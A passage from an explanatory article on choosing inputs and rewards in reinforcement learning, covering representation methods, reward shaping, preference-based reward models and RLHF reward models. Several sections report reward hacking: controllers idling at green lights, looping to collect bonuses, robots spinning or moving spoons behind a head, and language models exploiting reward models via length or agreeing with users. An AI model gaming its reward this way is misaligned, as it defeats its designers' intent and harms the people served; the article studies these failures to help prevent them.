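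A code trained to predict the action, using what engineers call an inverse model, can leave out information that the controller needs, such as the colour of a traffic light. The car's movement shows whether the driver chose to stop or go, whatever the colour, so recording the colour doesn't improve the prediction. But a controller using a code without the colour can't obey the light. Requiring the code to predict the immediate reward as well doesn't solve the problem in this example, because the states that the code merges have the same immediate reward.

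Rakelly confirmed this in a simple video game where the player moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. The player can't influence the fruit, and the inverse model's code recorded the fruit's position poorly. A controller trained on that code learned more slowly and scored lower than one trained on a code that predicts the next code. The difference grew when coloured circles filled the background, probably because the inverse code recorded some of the circles instead of the fruit. Learning directly from the images failed completely when the circles were present.

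Robots have the same problem with targets they can't move. Raffin, Hill and colleagues found in *Decoupling Feature Extraction from Policy Learning* (2019) that an inverse model captures the robot's position but not the target's. They therefore split a code of 200 numbers, using two for the inverse model and training the other 198 to reconstruct the image and predict the reward. This recorded the target better than training all 200 numbers on every objective.

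Both studies also suggest that a designer can check the finished code by training a small network to recover known quantities from it, such as the fruit's position. If the network can't recover a quantity that the task requires, the encoder has probably discarded it.

### Measuring how different two situations are

Bisimulation distances tell the encoder directly which situations to treat alike. The distance between two states is

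d(s₁, s₂) = |r₁ − r₂| + γ × (distance between their possible next states)

where r₁ and r₂ are the average rewards under the current controller. Training adjusts the encoder until the distances between codes match these distances. Two images of the same robot against different backgrounds lead to the same rewards and the same futures, so they should get the same code. States that differ only slightly in rewards or futures get similar codes.

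Averaging rewards over actions can make states that need different actions look the same. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two states. In the first, the controller chooses equally often between action A, which earns 0, and action B, which earns 1. In the second, it chooses equally often between A, which still earns 0, and action C, which earns 1. Both states average 0.5, and the standard distance between them is zero. If an encoder merges them, the decision stage cannot tell whether to choose B or C.

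Their revised distance compares the rewards for every pair of actions and averages the gaps. Here the gaps are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the average is 0.5. But it also puts each state 0.5 away from itself, so the revised distance can't be the only reason for the better results. Zhang and colleagues also encoded each state together with its action and let training adjust the balance between immediate and future differences. In most of their tests, removing either of these changes lowered the score.

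The comparison covered nine simulated control tasks with camera images. Two older bisimulation methods, MICo and SimSR, were each added to an ordinary controller, DrQ-v2, and each did worse than DrQ-v2 alone on seven of the nine tasks. With the revisions, MICo beat DrQ-v2 alone on eight tasks and SimSR beat it on all nine. In a task where an arm has to reach a small target, DrQ-v2 alone scored 572, and the revisions raised MICo from 307 to 963 and SimSR from 95 to 857. Each bisimulation result averages only three training runs. The tasks had no added distractors, so the results do not show how well the revised methods filter out noise.

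Luo and colleagues tested five bisimulation methods under noise, with less favourable results. SimSR did best on numerical inputs and RAP did best on images. But plain SAC was surprisingly competitive, and so was DeepMDP, which predicts the reward and the next code without using distances. SimSR's success came largely from predicting the next code and scaling every code to the same length. When the researchers trained encoders on the distance alone, it did little to filter out distractors. A designer would therefore do well to try prediction and normalisation before adding a distance.

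Bisimulation also makes the code specific to one reward. Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026) show in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* that the method can drop features that don't affect the current reward, even if the controller needs them for its next task. In their tests, it was also sensitive to noise that carries over from one step to the next. They attribute this to its forward predictor, which can presumably reduce its error by tracking such noise.

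Their alternative uses empowerment, which measures how many different outcomes a controller can reliably bring about. The controller learns a range of skills, and a second network is trained to predict which skill the controller used, given the starting state and a later one. Noise that the controller can't influence doesn't help with this prediction, so the codes can leave it out.

Bastankhah and colleagues tested this in a maze with two real inputs and five noise inputs, on the Ant robot with 29 real and ten noise inputs, and in a simulated kitchen with camera images. In all three, the code varied at least roughly a thousand times more with the real inputs than with the noise. Controllers trained on these codes also earned more reward than those trained on the raw noisy inputs.

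The theory covers only rewards that depend on things the controller can influence, or on things that affect what it can do. A traffic light changes what the driver should do but not how the car moves, so it counts as noise under this definition. Empowerment could therefore discard the light's colour for much the same reason as an inverse model.

### Comparing several training environments

The third signal is whether a relationship stays the same when the surroundings change. In *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020) assume that the training environments share the same underlying task but differ in irrelevant details. Their method keeps the variables that predict the reward in the same way in every environment, then the variables that predict those, and so on. It needs the additional variables because some affect later rewards without affecting the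 present one. In a standard pole-balancing task, for example, the cart's position and the pole's angle determine the immediate reward, but predicting future rewards also requires their velocities.

In one test, controllers for a similar pole task received extra inputs that were copies of the real ones, multiplied by 1 in one training environment and by 2 in another. The real inputs contained a little noise and the copies did not, which gave the controllers a reason to rely on the copies. When the multiplier was 3 in the final test, the controller trained for invariance lost much less of its performance than one trained on the combined data from the training environments.

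This approach can't identify a distractor that never varies. If every training room has blue walls, the data do not show whether the colour matters. When Zhang and colleagues trained on only one background colour, their method could not separate the simulated robot from its background, but adding a second colour reduced the error on new colours. The method also assumes that details that differ between environments never affect the reward, so it can discard too much when one does.

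The version that selects individual inputs assumes linear relationships, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The version for images uses neural networks instead, but is no longer guaranteed to find exactly the right variables.

### More numbers without more information

Surprisingly, adding inputs can help, even though all these methods aim to remove something. *Can Increasing Input Dimensionality Improve Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Ota, Oiki and colleagues, 2020) introduces OFENet, a network that adds 240 learned numbers to a robot's observation. The controller for the two-legged Walker2d therefore receives 257 inputs instead of 17. Each layer of OFENet passes on its input along with the new numbers it computes, so the original observation stays available. OFENet learns to predict the next observation while the controller learns its task.

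The table shows the best average scores for SAC controllers. The controllers in the two right-hand columns use a different encoder, which predicts the reward and its own next code.

| Robot | Original inputs | With OFENet | Other encoder, a third as many numbers | Other encoder, as many numbers as OFENet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,317 | 3,512 | 751 | 869 |
| Walker2d | 3,402 | 5,237 | 667 | 627 |
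| HalfCheetah | 14,116 | 16,964 | 1,957 | 11,346 |
| Ant | 5,953 | 8,086 | 4,951 | 2,368 |
| Humanoid | 6,093 | 9,561 | 3,458 | 332 |

The last column shows that a long code doesn't help by itself. On Ant, enlarging the ordinary SAC network to the same total size helped less than OFENet. Training OFENet on the reward alone, without predicting the next observation, gave much lower scores.

These results do not contradict the case for using less information, because a function of the inputs can add dimensions but no information. If S is the state, X the observation and f any function, then

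I(S; f(X)) ≤ I(S; X)

Suppose a room's temperature is equally likely to be 2 degrees below target, 1 below, 1 above or 2 above. The deviation from target, x, carries 2 bits of information. Adding x² as a second input leaves the total at 2 bits, because x determines x². But the rule "switch on the heating or cooling if the room is 2 degrees off" then needs one threshold on x² instead of two on x. Adding a coin toss as the second input instead would raise the total to 3 bits without helping the controller.

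OFENet's extra numbers, like x², are computed from inputs the learner already has. Grooten and colleagues instead added random noise, like the coin toss. In HalfCheetah at 90% noise, the learner received 153 extra numbers, fewer than OFENet adds, but each contained new, useless information that it had to filter out.

The poor results for the shortest codes do not refute the case for compression either. These robots' original inputs contained little redundancy, and Ota and colleagues suggest the encoder could not find a compact code for them. A short code from a poor encoder can lose information needed for the task.

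OFENet improves learning but was not designed to remove distractors. Ni and colleagues classify it among methods whose codes predict the whole next observation, which may include details irrelevant to the task. Ota and colleagues did manually exclude the external forces on Ant and the humanoid from the prediction, because these forces were too hard to predict. They did not test whether the controllers coped better with changed conditions.

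### Code size and transfer to real robots

Learned codes often need more numbers than the state they describe. In one of Raffin and colleagues' navigation tasks, two numbers for the robot's position and two for the target's are enough. For mobile navigation from images, however, the learned codes needed at least 50 numbers, and adding more made no difference. With OFENet, performance on HalfCheetah rose with the size of the code up to a point and then levelled off. A designer can therefore choose a large code and limit its information separately, as RPC does. One RPC controller had a code of 50 numbers but used only two of them when limited to 0.3 bits.

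Raffin and colleagues also compared inputs for a simulated wheeled robot. Controllers given the true positions earned an average reward of 244, compared with 238 for their divided code, 202 for the output of a random, untrained network, and 185 for raw images. The random network's result suggests that an arbitrary transformation can preserve most of the useful information in a simple image. In a simpler navigation task, raw images did about as well as the divided code, so a separate encoder is not always worth the effort. When the controllers' movements were replayed on a real robot, the movements learned from the better codes were more stable than those learned from raw images.

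Petropoulakis, Gräf and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of transfer more directly in *State Representations as Incentives for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained controllers in simulation to position a robot arm above a foam box, then ran them on a real arm with the box in 50 places.

| What the controller received | Best success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
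| Nine exact numbers: distance to the box and joint angles | 100% | 100% |
| Code trained to reconstruct the image and outline the gripper and box | 100% | 84% |
| Code trained only to reconstruct the image | 92% | 60% |
| The same nine numbers, estimated from the image | 94% | 52% |
| The image, with the encoder trained only by the reward | 78% | 24% |

Training an encoder only to reconstruct the image gives every pixel equal weight, although the gripper and the box fill a small part of the frame. Training it to outline them as well raised success on the real arm from 60% to 84%. The designer still had to know what mattered for the task, but used that knowledge to choose a training target instead of a list of inputs.

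The fourth row shows a risk of very compact codes. The nine estimated numbers did worse than the 128-number codes from the image reconstructions, probably because all nine have to be accurate. Petropoulakis and colleagues calculate that an error of 2 degrees in a joint angle can move the hand of a 1.5-metre arm by about 5 cm, enough to miss the box. They suggest that estimating the hand's position directly would have worked better than estimating the joint angles. The perfect score in the first row depended on the controller receiving the box's exact position, which a robot with only a camera would have to work out from the image.

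## Choosing what the reward measures and what a reward model sees

Choosing the wrong inputs for the reward can teach a controller the wrong task, while choosing the wrong inputs for the controller can make it worse at the intended task. A heater controller without a window sensor heats the room badly. A heater controller rewarded only for saving electricity learns to keep the heater off, and the room gets colder as the controller gets better at earning its reward.

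Designers can either write a reward as a formula or train a reward model, a function that learns to score behaviour, usually from people's comparisons. They have to choose how many terms the formula has or which inputs the model receives.

### One source of reward for driving

Most recent rewards for learning to drive in simulation add up many terms. Roach, a widely used driving controller, earns reward for staying close to a desired speed, position and orientation, which handwritten rules compute at every moment. These terms give the controller immediate feedback, but Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues found in *CaRL* (2025) that they can also reward bad driving. Controllers trained with Roach's reward sometimes learned to wait at green traffic lights. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car gets the full speed reward. If the light is red for 50 seconds of every minute,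 a car that stays there gets that full reward 83% of the time.

CaRL's reward comes only from progress along the route:

r = RC × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

RC is the percentage of the route that the car completed in this step. Each p is a penalty factor that equals 1 while the car obeys a rule, such as the speed limit, and is lower when the car breaks it. T is 1 for collisions and red-light violations, and 0 otherwise. A collision or other major infraction ends the episode, so the car can earn nothing more. The whole route is worth 100 points, so the car cannot earn more by stalling.

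Multiplying the terms instead of adding them also removes an incentive to stay parked. If an additive reward gives up to one point each for speed, position and orientation, a car parked in its lane gets 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. A beginner that accelerates but can't steer might get 1 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.7, while a good driver gets 3. Parking is a local optimum because small changes lower the score even though a large change would raise it. Under CaRL's reward, the parked car gets nothing and the beginner earns something for the distance it covers. Jaeger and colleagues keep T small so that the risk of a crash does not cancel out what the beginner earns.

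They trained controllers on both rewards using the same learning method, PPO, at two mini-batch sizes. The mini-batch size is the number of recorded steps the learner averages over for each update. The driving score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions. Each figure is an average of five training runs.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
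|---|---|---|
| Roach, many terms | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL, route completion | 21 | 38 |

With the larger mini-batch, the controller trained on Roach's reward got stuck on many routes in the local optimum of not driving. By the end of training it had begun to accelerate but had not learned to steer. It may have gotten stuck because averaging over more steps removes random variation that would otherwise push the learner out of a local optimum.

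The best scores for the two rewards, 38 and 34, are close given the variation between runs, and Roach's reward did better with the standard mini-batch. The simpler reward's main advantage is that it works with large mini-batches, which let many simulators run in parallel. With a mini-batch of 16,384, Jaeger and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million steps to 300 million, and the score rose from 31 to 64. Roach scored 22 with its original settings, but it was trained on a thirtieth of the data, so the reward does not account for the whole difference. A planner with handwritten rules scored 73, helped by advance information about which type of hazard would appear.

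CaRL's reward is simple in that it has only one source of points, but it still measures collisions, red lights, speed and comfort. It also needed an addition for a second simulator, nuPlan, where every episode lasts 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route early. After finishing, the car would have had no reason to avoid a crash, so Jaeger and colleagues added a small reward for each moment without a crash. They also caution that PPO learns from the rewards of whole stretches of driving, and that methods that learn step by step may have more trouble with so little guidance.

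### Adding hints without changing the best controller

Designers often make a simple reward easier to learn from by adding bonuses for intermediate steps, but this reward shaping can change which controller is best. Suppose a robot has to pick up a key and open a door. Opening the door gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the designer adds a bonus of 0.2 for picking up the key. The discount factor γ is 0.9. If the robot can drop the key and pick it up again, it can collect the bonus every second step, for a total of 0.2/(1 − 0.9²) = 1.05. Going on to the door, ten steps away, gives only 0.2 + 0.9¹⁰ = 0.55, so the best controller never opens the door.

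Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potential is 0.2 while the robot holds the key and 0 otherwise, picking up the key gives a reward of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Dropping it one step later gives a reward of −0.2, or −0.18 after discounting, so the two rewards sum to zero.

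The same cancellation happens over a whole episode. Starting from state s₀, the discounted additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

Each positive term cancels with the negative term in the next bracket. If the potential is zero where the episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The controller's actions cannot change the starting state, so shaping changes every controller's total by the same amount and leaves the best controller unchanged. An ordinary bonus has no matching deduction, so it may favour controllers that collect it repeatedly.

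The potential still affects how quickly the controller learns. If Φ(s) equals the best possible total reward from state s, and the task involves no chance, the shaped reward is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. The controller could then learn each decision from a single step. A designer who knew these values would not need to train a controller, but a rough estimate of them, such as minus the distance to the door, can also speed up learning.

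Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the guarantee applies to a potential that stays fixed during training. Many current methods revise their hints as they learn, so they must meet further conditions for the guarantee to hold. The guarantee also does not ensure that a learner will find the best controller.

Even a small ordinary bonus can do a lot of harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a task in which a controller can stay at an intermediate goal or go on to the final one, after which it has to wait a long time for another chance. For example, if the final goal gives a reward of 100 once every 10,000 steps, it averages 0.01 per step, so a bonus of 0.05 per step at the intermediate goal makes staying there more rewarding.

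### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now write reward functions from a description of a task. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this mainly on small grid worlds, using Claude Haiku 4.5. In one version, the model wrote a reward function once, and in another it revised the function up to three times, using results from short training runs and warnings about common faults. The table shows average success over ten runs.

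| Task | No added reward | One attempt | With revisions | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Added rewards helped greatly on DoorKey, where the controller had to find a key and open a door, but on LavaGap and FourRooms every added reward did worse than none. One function for DoorKey gave 0.02 points for each step forward, so the controller learned to walk in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time. The language model's functions did not follow the potential-based formula, which protects against this.

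On DoorKey, the choice of reward function affected success far more than chance in training did. Wang and colleagues trained five times with each of five functions, and differences between the functions accounted for about 96% of the variation in success. A designer should therefore try several functions before blaming the learning method.

It is less clear whether the revisions themselves helped. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with three language models and two tasks, but included the warnings and a full description of the task in the first request. None of the six differences between the first attempt and the revised version was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Much of the gain in the table may therefore have come from the warnings rather than the training results.

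One of their tests also removed one of the reward functions' usual inputs, a text description of each event in the grid. This raised success on KeyCorridor from 55.2% to 86.8% and lowered it on DoorKey by only 2.2 percentage points. The description seems to have led the language model to write overly specific rules. But the result is only suggestive, because the test had just five runs per version, success varied widely between runs, and the language model wrote new functions for each version.

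### Reward models that pass their tests

People often find it easier to compare two examples of behaviour than to write a formula for good behaviour. A reward model learns from such comparisons by giving each recording a total score R. Training adjusts the scores so that this formula predicts people's choices as well as possible:

P(B preferred to A) = e^R(B) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

The formula predicts that people will choose B over A 73% of the time if B's score is 1 point higher, and 95% of the time if it is 3 points higher.

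In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this method on simulated robots that had to reach a target, feed a person, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. The true reward for each task was known. Each reward model learned from 52,326 comparisons, labelled without error using the true reward, and received every variable that the true reward depends on. The researchers then trained some controllers on the learned reward and others on the true reward, with three runs of each.

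| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The controllers trained on learned rewards performed poorly despite scoring well on those rewards. In Reacher, the controller trained on the learned reward averaged 45.0 on it, while the controller trained on the true reward averaged only 3.4 on the learned reward but was far more successful at the task. The reward models had learned to rely on false cues, as cloned controllers do under causal confusion, and the controllers trained on them then found behaviour that scored too highly because of those cues.

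In feeding, the false cue was the direction from the spoon to the mouth. Suppose three recordings end with the spoon 20 cm in front of the mouth, 10 cm in front of it, and at the mouth. The rules "closer is better" and "further forward is better" rank all three in the same order. If the spoon goes 10 cm past the mouth, the first rule lowers the score and the second raises it. In most of the training recordings, the spoon approached from the front, so training did little to favor the first rule over the second. The robot learned to move the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

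Accuracy on held-out comparisons was also a poor guide to which reward model to use. When Tien and colleagues added errors to the comparisons, some models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse controllers than models with 98.5% accuracy that had less training data. Enlarging the network had mixed effects. On a scale where 0 means equivalent to the true reward, a larger model was slightly closer to the true reward than a smaller one in situations from the training data (0.21 against 0.23), but further from it in the situations that the controllers reached (0.71 against 0.60). A reward model therefore needs the same kind of closed-loop check as a cloned controller, which means training a controller on it and observing what that controller does.

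### Removing, adding and hiding inputs

Eight of the Reacher model's 13 inputs were distractors: the sines and cosines of the joint angles, the joint speeds and the target's coordinates. In the training data, high joint speeds were weakly correlated with high reward. The controller learned to fold its arm and spin, reaching speeds that the training data did not cover. Removing the distractors greatly improved its performance, which fell almost linearly with the number left in.

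This did not help in feeding, because the reward requires the spoon's signed distance from the mouth, and that input also makes the wrong rule easy to learn. Supplying the distance without its direction might work better, although Tien and colleagues did not test this.

They did find that a better encoding can help in itch scratching. A movement counts as a scratch only if the tool touches the target, has moved far enough since its last contact, and does not press too hard. The reward model received all the necessary measurements but did not learn to combine them, even with more data, a larger network or fewer distractors. Adding one yes-or-no input, "scratched", greatly improved performance. Like the extra numbers from OFENet, this input added no information. But the designer had to know exactly what counts as a scratch, which is a large part of the reward the model was supposed to learn.

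Hiding a relevant input did much more damage. When the feeding model could not observe the food, success fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the person's mouth but spilled the food on the way. The 97% and the 60.3% in the table come from separate comparisons, so only the drop within this test is informative.

A controller trained on the true reward reached 99% success even though it could not observe the food either. The reward depended on where the food ended up, but the controller could learn how to hold the spoon without that information. An input that the controller does not need can therefore be essential for the reward, so a designer who removes an input from the controller should not automatically remove it from the reward model.

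Better comparisons can sometimes deal with a distractor without removing it. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) trained an agent to walk to a goal while holding a glass of water. The water ripples as the agent moves and settles when it stops. If every recorded run goes straight to the goal and stops there, calm water predicts success, so a reward model may learn to reward stopping anywhere.

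Their method selects the recordings that should be most informative for the reward model and uses questions about them to build a single ranking. Placing an eighth recording in a ranked list of seven takes at most three questions if there are no ties, and produces seven comparisons. The average return rose from 12.9 to 18.1 in the simplest task and from 8.7 to 17.7 in a task with lava. These averages come from only five runs with few errors in the comparisons, and the statistical evidence is modest.

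### Why omissions are dangerous in a reward

Training pushes a controller to exploit anything the reward leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study this with a model in which people care about several attributes of the world, the reward measures only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. They prove that if a system maximising this reward settles into a final state, every unmeasured attribute is at its lowest possible level in that state. If one were higher, the system could lower it, use the freed resources to raise a measured attribute, and so increase its reward.

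Suppose a system divides 100 units between a and b. The true value is √a + √b, but the reward measures only a. The system starts with 20 units in a and gradually moves the other 80 there.

| a | b | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 10.0 |

The true value rises at first, so the reward would appear to work in an early test. The true value then falls below its starting level while the reward keeps rising. If the true value were ln a + ln b instead, it would fall without limit as b approached zero.

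Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be unlimited when, roughly, the unmeasured attributes can fall so far that no amount of the others possible with the available resources can make up for it. They illustrate this with a system that recommends content. People care about its advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Advertising revenue is easy to measure, but community well-being is extremely hard to measure. Whichever two attributes the reward includes, the total value of all four eventually falls below its starting level.

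One remedy is to change the reward as conditions change. In the example with a and b, the designer could start rewarding b once a passed 50, and switch back once b passed 50, which would keep the true value close to 14.1. This requires someone to notice which attribute is being neglected. The theory assumes that every attribute competes for resources and that the system keeps optimising as long as it can, so a limited controller may do less harm.

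Measuring more things does not guarantee a good reward. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) distinguishes rewards that give the right quantities the wrong weights, use the wrong measure for a concept, or measure only part of the relevant area. For example, a heater's reward could give comfort too little weight, measure the radiator's temperature instead of the room's, or measure only the living room. In some of the study's tests, the true reward dropped suddenly as the controllers became more capable, so a reward that works for a weak controller may fail for a stronger one.

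### Bottlenecks in reward models for language models

A language model is also a controller, since it chooses words in response to the text so far. Developers commonly train language models using a separate reward model, which is trained on people's comparisons of answers. The reward model receives the whole text, so the designer cannot simply remove distractors from a list of inputs.

Length is the best-known false cue. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) explains that the answers people prefer are disproportionately long, so a reward model can learn to score length instead of quality. Training against that model can then make answers much longer.

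Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, apply an information bottleneck like the one in the previous section, with people's preferences as the quantity to predict. Their reward model, InfoRM, computes the score from a short code S of the text X. If Y records which answer people preferred, training maximises

I(S; Y) − β × I(X; S | Y)

The first term rewards information about the preference, and the second charges a price β for any other information about the text.

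In practice, each number in the code is a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, both of which depend on the text. Training charges for the difference between this curve and a fixed one centred on zero. If the fixed curve has a standard deviation of 1, the cost is

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A number with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every text carries no information and incurs no penalty. One with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 incurs a penalty of 2.3 nats, or about 3.3 bits. The model should therefore use such a number only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

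Miao and colleagues used InfoRM to train four language models with seven or eight billion parameters. GPT-4 compared their answers with those of models trained with a standard reward model. Some of the standard versions also had a KL penalty, which keeps a language model's behaviour close to what it was before this training. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that the InfoRM version won and lost, and the rest were ties.

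| Language model | Helpfulness, no KL penalty | Harmlessness, no KL penalty | Helpfulness, rival with KL penalty | Harmlessness, rival with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 58.5 to 13.9 | 63.6 to 7.6 | 64.4 to 9.9 | 34.9 to 28.4 |
| Llama3-8B | 40.5 to 20.1 | 69.2 to 6.5 | 63.1 to 12.1 | 25.1 to 27.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 75.5 to 8.6 | 68.6 to 9.5 | 70.5 to 9.1 | 37.6 to 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.1 to 13.4 | 69.7 to 5.9 | 62.1 to 14.7 | 29.7 to 37.8 |

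InfoRM clearly beat the standard reward model without the penalty. But on harmlessness, adding the penalty to the standard model made the two roughly equal, and with Qwen2.5-7B the standard version did better. A designer who mainly wants to prevent harmful answers should therefore try the penalty before building a bottleneck.

The compact code can also help detect answers that exploit the reward model. Miao and colleagues found that, in InfoRM's code, these answers were far from those the language model typically gave before reinforcement learning. They found no such pattern in a standard reward model. They measured how far answers were from typical ones using the Mahalanobis distance, which for a single number is how many standard deviations it is from the average.

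Subtracting a multiple of this distance from the reward improved the results further. With this change, InfoRM on Qwen2.5-7B won 33.9% of harmlessness comparisons against the standard model with the KL penalty and lost 27.1%. But GPT-4 both judged the answers and identified the ones that exploited the reward, so the tests could miss any false cue that both GPT-4 and the reward models rely on.

Tien and colleagues tried a related idea with less success. They penalised their robots for moving away from the situations in the reward model's training data, but performance got worse because the controllers learned to exploit the penalty too. The penalty may work better in InfoRM because the code has already discarded much of the irrelevant variation, but the tasks are too different to be sure.

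Other methods try to separate relevant from irrelevant information instead of limiting the total. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) assume that both relevant and irrelevant hidden factors produce the text. They prove that, under their assumptions, a method can recover the relevant factors even without a proxy for the irrelevant ones. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), a reward model built on a similar separation gave nearly the same average score to mathematical answers of every length (standard deviation 0.03). The ordinary reward models in that test favoured shorter answers, so the direction of the length bias depends on the data.

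Making a reward model ignore length can also do harm, because people sometimes have good reason to want a longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites 2025 experiments in which two common corrections for length each lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on questions where people preferred the longer answer. The paper also argues that correcting one false cue can lead the language model to exploit others, such as agreeing with the user or sounding confident.

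*One Bias After Another* (2026) proposes the more precise goal that length should not affect the score when correctness stays the same. It tests this with school mathematics questions because a correct answer can be given in a few words or at length (the verbose versions average 477 words). The reward model fails if wordiness alone makes it score a correct answer below a wrong one. A designer can test other suspected false cues the same way, by changing only the cue and checking whether the score changes.

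## Checking whether fewer inputs make a controller easier to understand

Another argument for simple inputs is that they make a controller easier to understand. A controller's actions are easier to predict or explain when its inputs have familiar names, when it has few inputs, and when a person can follow the rule that maps inputs to actions. A controller can have any of these properties without the others, and most of the evidence concerns the names and the rule rather than the number of inputs.

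### Names, length and rules

Suppose a boiler controller for ten offices receives each office's temperature and whether its window is open, which makes 20 inputs. The rule "run the boiler if any office with a shut window is below 19 degrees" uses all 20, and most people could apply it after reading it once. Now suppose an encoder compresses the inputs into four numbers. The new rule may be as short as "run the boiler if the third number is above 0.05", but nobody could tell from it whether opening a window would turn the boiler off.

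A controller with a short list of familiar inputs can also be hard to understand. The standard pole-balancing task has four inputs: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and turning speed. If the controller is a neural network with two layers of 64 units and two possible actions, reproducing one decision takes 4 × 64 + 64 × 64 + 64 × 2 = 4,480 multiplications, while the boiler rule takes at most 20 comparisons. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) proposes counting such operations to estimate how much work a person needs to simulate a model.

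| Controller | Familiar names | Few inputs | Readable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten temperatures and ten windows, one-sentence rule | yes | no | yes |
| Four learned numbers, one threshold | no | yes | yes |
| Four named measurements, neural network | yes | yes | no |

*Learning Interpretable Policies in Hindsight-Observable POMDPs through Partially Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Lanier, Xu and colleagues) compares two ways of reducing images of the pole task to four numbers. A network trained to estimate the four real quantities had a mean squared error of 0.20. The four-number code learned by a controller trained on reward alone had an error of 56. This measure can understate how readable a code is, because a code that stored the pole's angle in other units would also score badly. But the result shows that a person could not read the learned code directly, even though it was as short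 as the true state.

Inputs with familiar names may not make a controller easier to understand either. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (2022) argues that the inputs themselves must be interpretable, but it also cites a finding that features chosen by people did not necessarily help people classify examples better than those chosen by a model.

### The Pong player that followed the wrong paddle

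In the video game Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built a Pong controller whose reasoning a person can inspect. A concept bottleneck is a stage that passes on only quantities with a meaning people know, and their controller has two of them in a row:

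1. The first bottleneck lists the objects on the screen, with properties such as position, size and colour.
2. The second applies fixed formulas to the objects, such as the distance between two of them or the speed of one.
3. A small neural network learns by reinforcement learning to choose actions from these quantities.
4. An extraction method turns the network into a decision tree, which chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no tests.

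Delfosse and colleagues followed the tree's tests in one game situation and found that it chose its move from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The opponent's paddle follows the ball with a small delay, so their heights have a correlation of 99.6%. The controller had learned to rely on the opponent's height, a false cue that almost always led to the right move.

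Controllers that learned from images had the same fault, but it was harder to find. Delfosse and colleagues mapped which parts of an image influenced a decision. These importance maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from a good player. Like the sensor scores for walking robots, the maps showed how much each object mattered but not how the controller used it.

To confirm the fault, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but kept it playing. Both kinds of controller fell to about the level of random play. They then retrained the object-based controller without the opponent among its inputs. The table gives scores in the ordinary game, where the maximum is 21.

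| Player | Score |
|---|---|
| Object-based controller with the opponent as an input | 17.2 |
| Object-based controller without it | 17.5 |
| Image-based controller | 16.4 |
| Human reference | 14.6 |
| Random play | −20.7 |

The difference between 17.2 and 17.5 is well within the variation between runs, so ordinary games don't reveal any change. But the retrained controller could also play when the opponent was invisible. Delfosse and colleagues removed some other inputs at the same time, such as colours, but this is unlikely to explain why hiding the opponent no longer mattered.

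Removing an input fixed this controller, which supports the claim that simpler inputs improve robustness. However, a readable rule with named inputs exposed the fault while the input list was still long. If the tree had tested "input 14 minus input 9", nobody would have known to remove the opponent from the inputs.

### When extra inputs make the rule shorter

A decision tree usually compares one input at a time with a threshold, so it may need extra inputs to stay readable. Suppose the ball and the paddle can each be at 16 heights, and the right rule is "move up if the ball is higher than the paddle". A tree that receives only the two heights has to handle each paddle position separately, and the smallest one that is always right has 30 tests. Adding the difference between the heights as an input provides no new information, but it reduces the tree to one test.

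Delfosse and colleagues measured this effect by removing all the relations between objects. Performance fell in six of nine games for the decision trees, but in only one for the neural networks, which can compute the relations internally. Giving a controller fewer inputs may therefore make its rule longer.

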